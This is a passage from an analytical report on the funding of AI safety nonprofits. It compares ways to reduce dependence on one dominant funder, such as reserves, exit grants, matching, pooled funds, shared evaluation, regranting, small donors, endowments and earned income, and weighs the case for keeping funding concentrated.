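| Companies, mostly gifts of goods | 19% | 14% |
| Foundations and, in 2024, large individual gifts | 2% | 12% |
| Small individual gifts | 6% | 3% |

Many of these nonprofits had several funders within their main type of funding. Population Services International, a global health organisation, got more than 90% of its money from the US government's aid agency when its revenue was about $4 million. Once its revenue had passed $200 million, most of the money still came from governments, but these now included Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. Youth Villages, which helps troubled children, relied on state contracts but had them with many departments in several states.

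An AI safety organisation could do the same with foundations, though the table suggests that few nonprofits have become very large that way. In 2007 only two very large nonprofits relied mainly on foundations. In 2024 philanthropy was the main source of funding for 33, and the SSIR article warned that such organisations are vulnerable without multi-year commitments.

Both studies covered only organisations that succeeded, so they can't show how many others concentrated on one type of income and collapsed. The findings show that a large nonprofit doesn't need many types of income, but not that concentrating on one makes a nonprofit grow or that relying on one payer is safe.

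### Comparing the options

The right protection depends on the type of funding shock. The table leaves out money from governments and AI companies, which can also diversify an organisation's funding but brings the restrictions and conflicts of interest described earlier.

| Option | Protects best against | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Any loss or delay | They run out | Less research now |
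| Multi-year grants | Late renewals and changes of mind | Unpaid years may vanish in a bankruptcy | Less freedom for the funder |
| Promised exit grants | Changes of mind | Useless if the funder has no money | Paying for work the funder no longer wants |
| Limits on one funder's share | Loss of that funder | Other donors may leave at the same time | Slower growth |
| Pooled funds | Loss of one donor | One staff makes the decisions | Less control for donors |
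| Shared evaluation | Loss of one donor or one judge's support | Everyone waits for one process | Fees and evaluators' time |
| Regranting | Neglect by large funders | Small sums | Less checking of each grant |
| Small donors | Loss of any one donor | The public may lose interest | Constant fundraising |
| Endowment | Loss of a funder, for any reason | Investments can fall | A very large sum at the start |
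| Earned income | Loss of donations | Customers can leave too | Staff time and pressure from customers |

### Reserves, longer grants and exit grants

Reserves are the only protection in the table that doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, but they are expensive for the field as a whole. If the $566 million that the main grantmakers gave in 2025 is a rough guide to a year's costs, an extra six months of reserves for everyone would require $283 million. That is nearly twice what all the grantmakers other than Coefficient gave in 2025.

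Donors may also hesitate to support a group with money in the bank. A funder can help by stating in the grant that part of it is for reserves, so that other donors don't take the reserves as a sign that the group doesn't need more money.

A multi-year grant protects its recipient less as it nears its end. In the last months of its three-year grant, Epoch AI will be about as exposed as an organisation with annual funding, unless Coefficient has renewed early. A rolling grant avoids this because the funder decides each year whether to add another year, so the recipient of a three-year grant always has at least two years to prepare for losing funding. But a funder that gave $1 billion a year on these terms would always have between $2 billion and $3 billion committed to existing grantees, and would find it harder to support a promising new idea.

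A long grant paid in instalments still depends on the funder's finances. Paying the full grant at the start protects the recipient if the funder later loses its money, although a bankruptcy estate may still try to claw back some of the grant. Paying upfront also makes it harder for the funder to stop supporting a project that is going badly.

A funder could also promise, when it makes a grant, to pay six more months at the old rate if it decides to stop funding the grantee. For the organisation in the stress test, this would be $3.5 million, enough to extend its runway from seven months to 13. Such promises need not cost the funder much. If Coefficient had dropped grantees that together received 5% of its $409 million in 2025, the extra six months would have cost it about $10 million.

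An exit grant does the most good if the recipient can spend it freely, but only about half the money in MacArthur's final nuclear programme was unrestricted. The promise of an exit grant should also be in the grant agreement, so that the recipient can enforce it.

### Limits and matching

An organisation can cap the share of its budget that comes from any one funder. Its largest possible budget is its income from everyone except its largest funder, divided by one minus the cap. The organisation in the stress test gets $3 million from these other sources, so it could spend $6 million a year under a 50% cap and $5 million under a 40% cap. To keep its $10 million budget under a 40% cap, it would have to double its other income to $6 million.

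Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want a limit on how much they rely on its funding. It has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to help them find other donors, and it invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about matching.

Matching donations can make an organisation look safer while shortening its runway. Suppose new donors give the organisation in the stress test $5 million a year and the main funder adds another $5 million to match. The budget doubles to $20 million and the main funder's share falls from 70% to 60%. But the main funder now gives $12 million a year instead of $7 million, so if it left, the $4 million in reserves would cover the lost funding for four months instead of seven.

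If the new $5 million had replaced the main funder's money, that funder's share would have fallen to 20% and the runway would have risen to two years. The organisation wouldn't have grown, but the main funder could have spent the $5 million it saved on another group.

A third option is for the main funder to match donations to a grantee's reserves. If new donors made one-time gifts totaling $2 million and the main funder matched them, reserves would reach $8 million and the runway would be almost 14 months, with no increase in costs. This would be a good use of matching money for any grantee that is already growing quickly.

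All these calculations assume that the other donors keep giving, which is less likely if their wealth depends on the same companies as the main funder's.

### Pooled funds and shared evaluation

A pooled fund protects its grantees well against the loss of one donor if no donor supplies most of the money, as is the case at Astralis. According to Manifund, Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, and it aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. But it takes no unsolicited applications, so researchers its staff haven't noticed have no regular way to apply.

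A pooled fund can also attract new donors, as UK AISI found with the Alignment Project, but all its money depends on one decision. Coefficient usually advises donors separately, partly because policy groups need donors who suit their politics.

Shared evaluation separates the choice of projects from the control of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its version the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional sum given to an applicant would do. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant that evaluator thinks could use it best. Funders can simulate many ways of dividing their money among the evaluators before they decide.

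For example, an evaluator may think that a project's first $100,000 would be extremely valuable because it pays for a key researcher, but that its second $100,000 would do less good than another project's first. The algorithm would fund the researcher and then the other project. One enthusiastic evaluator can also get funding for an unusual idea that a committee might have voted down.

A fund can add evaluators without adding donors. In the second half of 2023, six evaluators advised two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. In 2025, twelve evaluators advised Tallinn alone, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Applicants in 2025 therefore depended less on any one evaluator's opinion, but losing a donor would have hurt them more.

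Lightcone Commons has several funders and had confirmed 15 evaluators by November 2026. Two of them, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also been evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The two processes are therefore less independent than they look, since people who apply to both may encounter some of the same evaluators and donors.

Evaluators and the platform share a 5% fee, with a discount for funders who give large amounts. On the $45 million expected for the first round, the fee would be at most $2.25 million, which is cheap if it saves each donor from hiring staff. The platform also lets some people make immediate grants on their own, and the next round's funders repay these grants if they support the same project. This could protect applicants from the delays that shared evaluation has had so far.

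### Regranting and small grants

Large grantmakers can't easily examine every request for a few thousand dollars. The table shows the results of four schemes for smaller grants. Manifund's figures run to June 2026 and BlueDot's to November 1.

| Scheme | Grants | Total | Average | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | 331 | $5.1 million | $15,400 | Payment possible within a week |
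| BlueDot rapid grants | 1,181 | $3.5 million | $3,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot career grants | 95 | $5.65 million | $59,500 | 12 days on average |
| grantmaking.ai | 33 | $1 million | $30,300 | A few weeks, as planned |

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors who have supported 201 projects since 2023. Each regrantor makes decisions alone and can approach people who haven't applied. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its own costs. It would rather regrantors find projects in their own networks that the large funders don't know about, and it thinks Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund is better suited to funding the yearly budgets of established organisations.

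Manifund's best-known success is its early grant to Timaeus. If the grant is treated as a purchase of start-up shares, as Manifund does, Coefficient's grant to Resolution, which Timaeus joined, would make Manifund's $143,000 stake worth $7.6 million. That is 53 times what Manifund paid and more than its whole regranting budget to date.

A bigger grant is a poor measure of research success because the organisation has yet to spend the money. Much of Resolution's value may also have come from its leader, Geoffrey Irving, and others outside Timaeus. Manifund chose the example in hindsight from hundreds of grants, while raising money for the next year. The example shows only that four regrantors noticed a promising group early and that a much larger funder later found its work worth supporting.

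Other examples are less dramatic but easier to interpret. In 2023 a regrantor gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200, which paid for five weeks of work on AI consciousness when he might otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when regrantors added $335,000, and Manifund considers that grant less exciting.

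Regrantors have also helped when other funding was ending. In June 2025 four of them gave $115,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, after it warned that its money would run out that month. In April 2026 one regrantor gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney. Four others gave Lightcone $135,000 in the 2025 programme, partly because they thought it had trouble raising money from the usual funders.

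Such sums can save a small project but not a large organisation. The $115,000 for Apart would cover the $7 million gap in the stress test for about six days.

More than 90% of BlueDot's 1,276 grants are rapid grants, but the 95 career grants account for over 60% of the $9.15 million awarded. Career grants could help someone like Korbinian Kettnaker, who lost his doctoral funding when FTX collapsed, because they can be large enough to replace that kind of funding and BlueDot usually decides within weeks. They would be less dependable if Coefficient, which helps fund BlueDot, left the field.

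The new site grantmaking.ai, housed under Manifund, received 581 applications for its first round in 2026 and gave its whole $1 million to 33 of them, or 5.7%. Reviewers screened out 143 projects and endorsed 91, nearly three times as many as received money. This suggests that a lack of money, not only a lack of good ideas, limited the round, although endorsing a project may not have meant recommending that it receive the full amount requested.

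One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, supplied the $1 million. The organisers had hoped to give about that much every month if the first round went well, but by November they had not announced a second. The reviewers were also Manifund regrantors. A new scheme can therefore give applicants another place to apply while adding only one donor and few new reviewers.

### Small donors, endowments and earned income

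Thousands of small donors are unlikely to all leave at once if their reasons for leaving are separate. But to replace $7 million a year, an organisation would need 70,000 people giving $100 each, or 7,000 giving $1,000. Foster and Perreault found that nonprofits funded mainly by individuals usually had a clear, simple message. The National Wild Turkey Federation, for example, raised most of its $87 million in 2003 from hunters through some 2,000 local chapters.

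A laboratory that studies how language models work internally would struggle to copy this. Campaign groups have a message that is easier to promote, but Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that they have also been very short of money. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, so this is a committed supporter's view. It still suggests that public concern about AI doesn't bring in money unless people organise it.

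An endowment pays an organisation's costs from investment returns. Replacing $7 million a year at a 4% payout would take an endowment of $175 million, more than Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. That money could not be spent on research now, which would be a serious drawback if the most important decisions about AI come within a few years. A fund meant to run out after ten years would need only $70 million, ignoring inflation and investment returns. Only two of the nonprofits in the 2024 study got most of their income from investments.

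Earned income has supported many more large nonprofits, but often after years of donations. One Acre Fund, which sells seed and other supplies to African farmers on credit, planned from the start to charge its customers. It raised its earned share from 43% in 2015 to 65% in 2022, according to SSIR.

AI safety research has fewer obvious customers. Some groups can sell training, rent out space or test AI systems, though testing for the companies that build them creates a conflict of interest. Others become companies. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Coefficient's support and is now a start-up with outside investors. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors for its new company in 2026. Outside investment frees an organisation from grantmakers, but investors will expect it to favour work that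 customers buy.

### The case for concentration

A single large funder saves its grantees a lot of work. Suppose an organisation's director spends three weeks a year on proposals, reports and meetings for each major funder. The director would have 49 weeks left for other work with one funder, but only 22 with ten. Several funders can also delay a project by waiting for one another to commit first.

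Grantmaking expertise is also scarce. Muehlhauser estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient could plausibly move more than $100 million in the first year. If ten foundations each needed people who understood AI safety well enough to make grants, they would compete for the same few candidates, many of whom could do safety research instead.

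Concentration can also make decisions faster. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's programme for new organisations, offers from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for a group ready to expand. A successful founder could raise money for years from people who already know the work.

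A large funder may also prevent harm. If ten funders assess a risky project independently, it can get funded because just one of them misjudges the danger, whereas a single careful funder can stop it by refusing. A funder that already knows most of the field can also organise a rescue quickly, as Open Philanthropy did for the Future Fund's grantees within weeks of the FTX bankruptcy.

These are good reasons for Coefficient to be large, but they don't all require it to be as dominant as it is. A shared application form would save directors much of the time they lose to extra funders. Lightcone Commons already accepts applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund, so applicants don't have to write a new one. Donors can also share evaluators without putting all their money in one organisation.

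The argument for concentrating expertise in one funder weakens as that funder grows. Manifund argues for regranting on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of projects that the professional has no time to find. Once good applicants are waiting for Coefficient to evaluate them, another funder with its own evaluators adds to the expertise in use instead of dividing it.

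A dominant funder that can stop a dangerous project can also stop a good one. Concentration also fails when that funder makes a mistake that nobody else is large enough to correct, as with Coefficient's slow start on technical safety grants.

The argument that concentrated funding makes a rescue easier to coordinate has the most serious gap, because in 2022 the rescuer and the bankrupt donor were different organisations with separate sources of money. If Coefficient lost its money or left the field, someone else would have to organise a rescue several times larger than the one after FTX, and the other grantmakers would get emergency requests from most of the field at once.

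Coefficient could pay for that rescue in advance by giving money to an independent emergency fund that it could not empty. Setting aside 5% of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 would give the fund $50 million, which could replace six months of lost support for 14 organisations like the one in the stress test, at $3.5 million each. The fund would have to keep the money in cash or government bonds, not AI shares, and have its own staff ready to decide which organisations to save.
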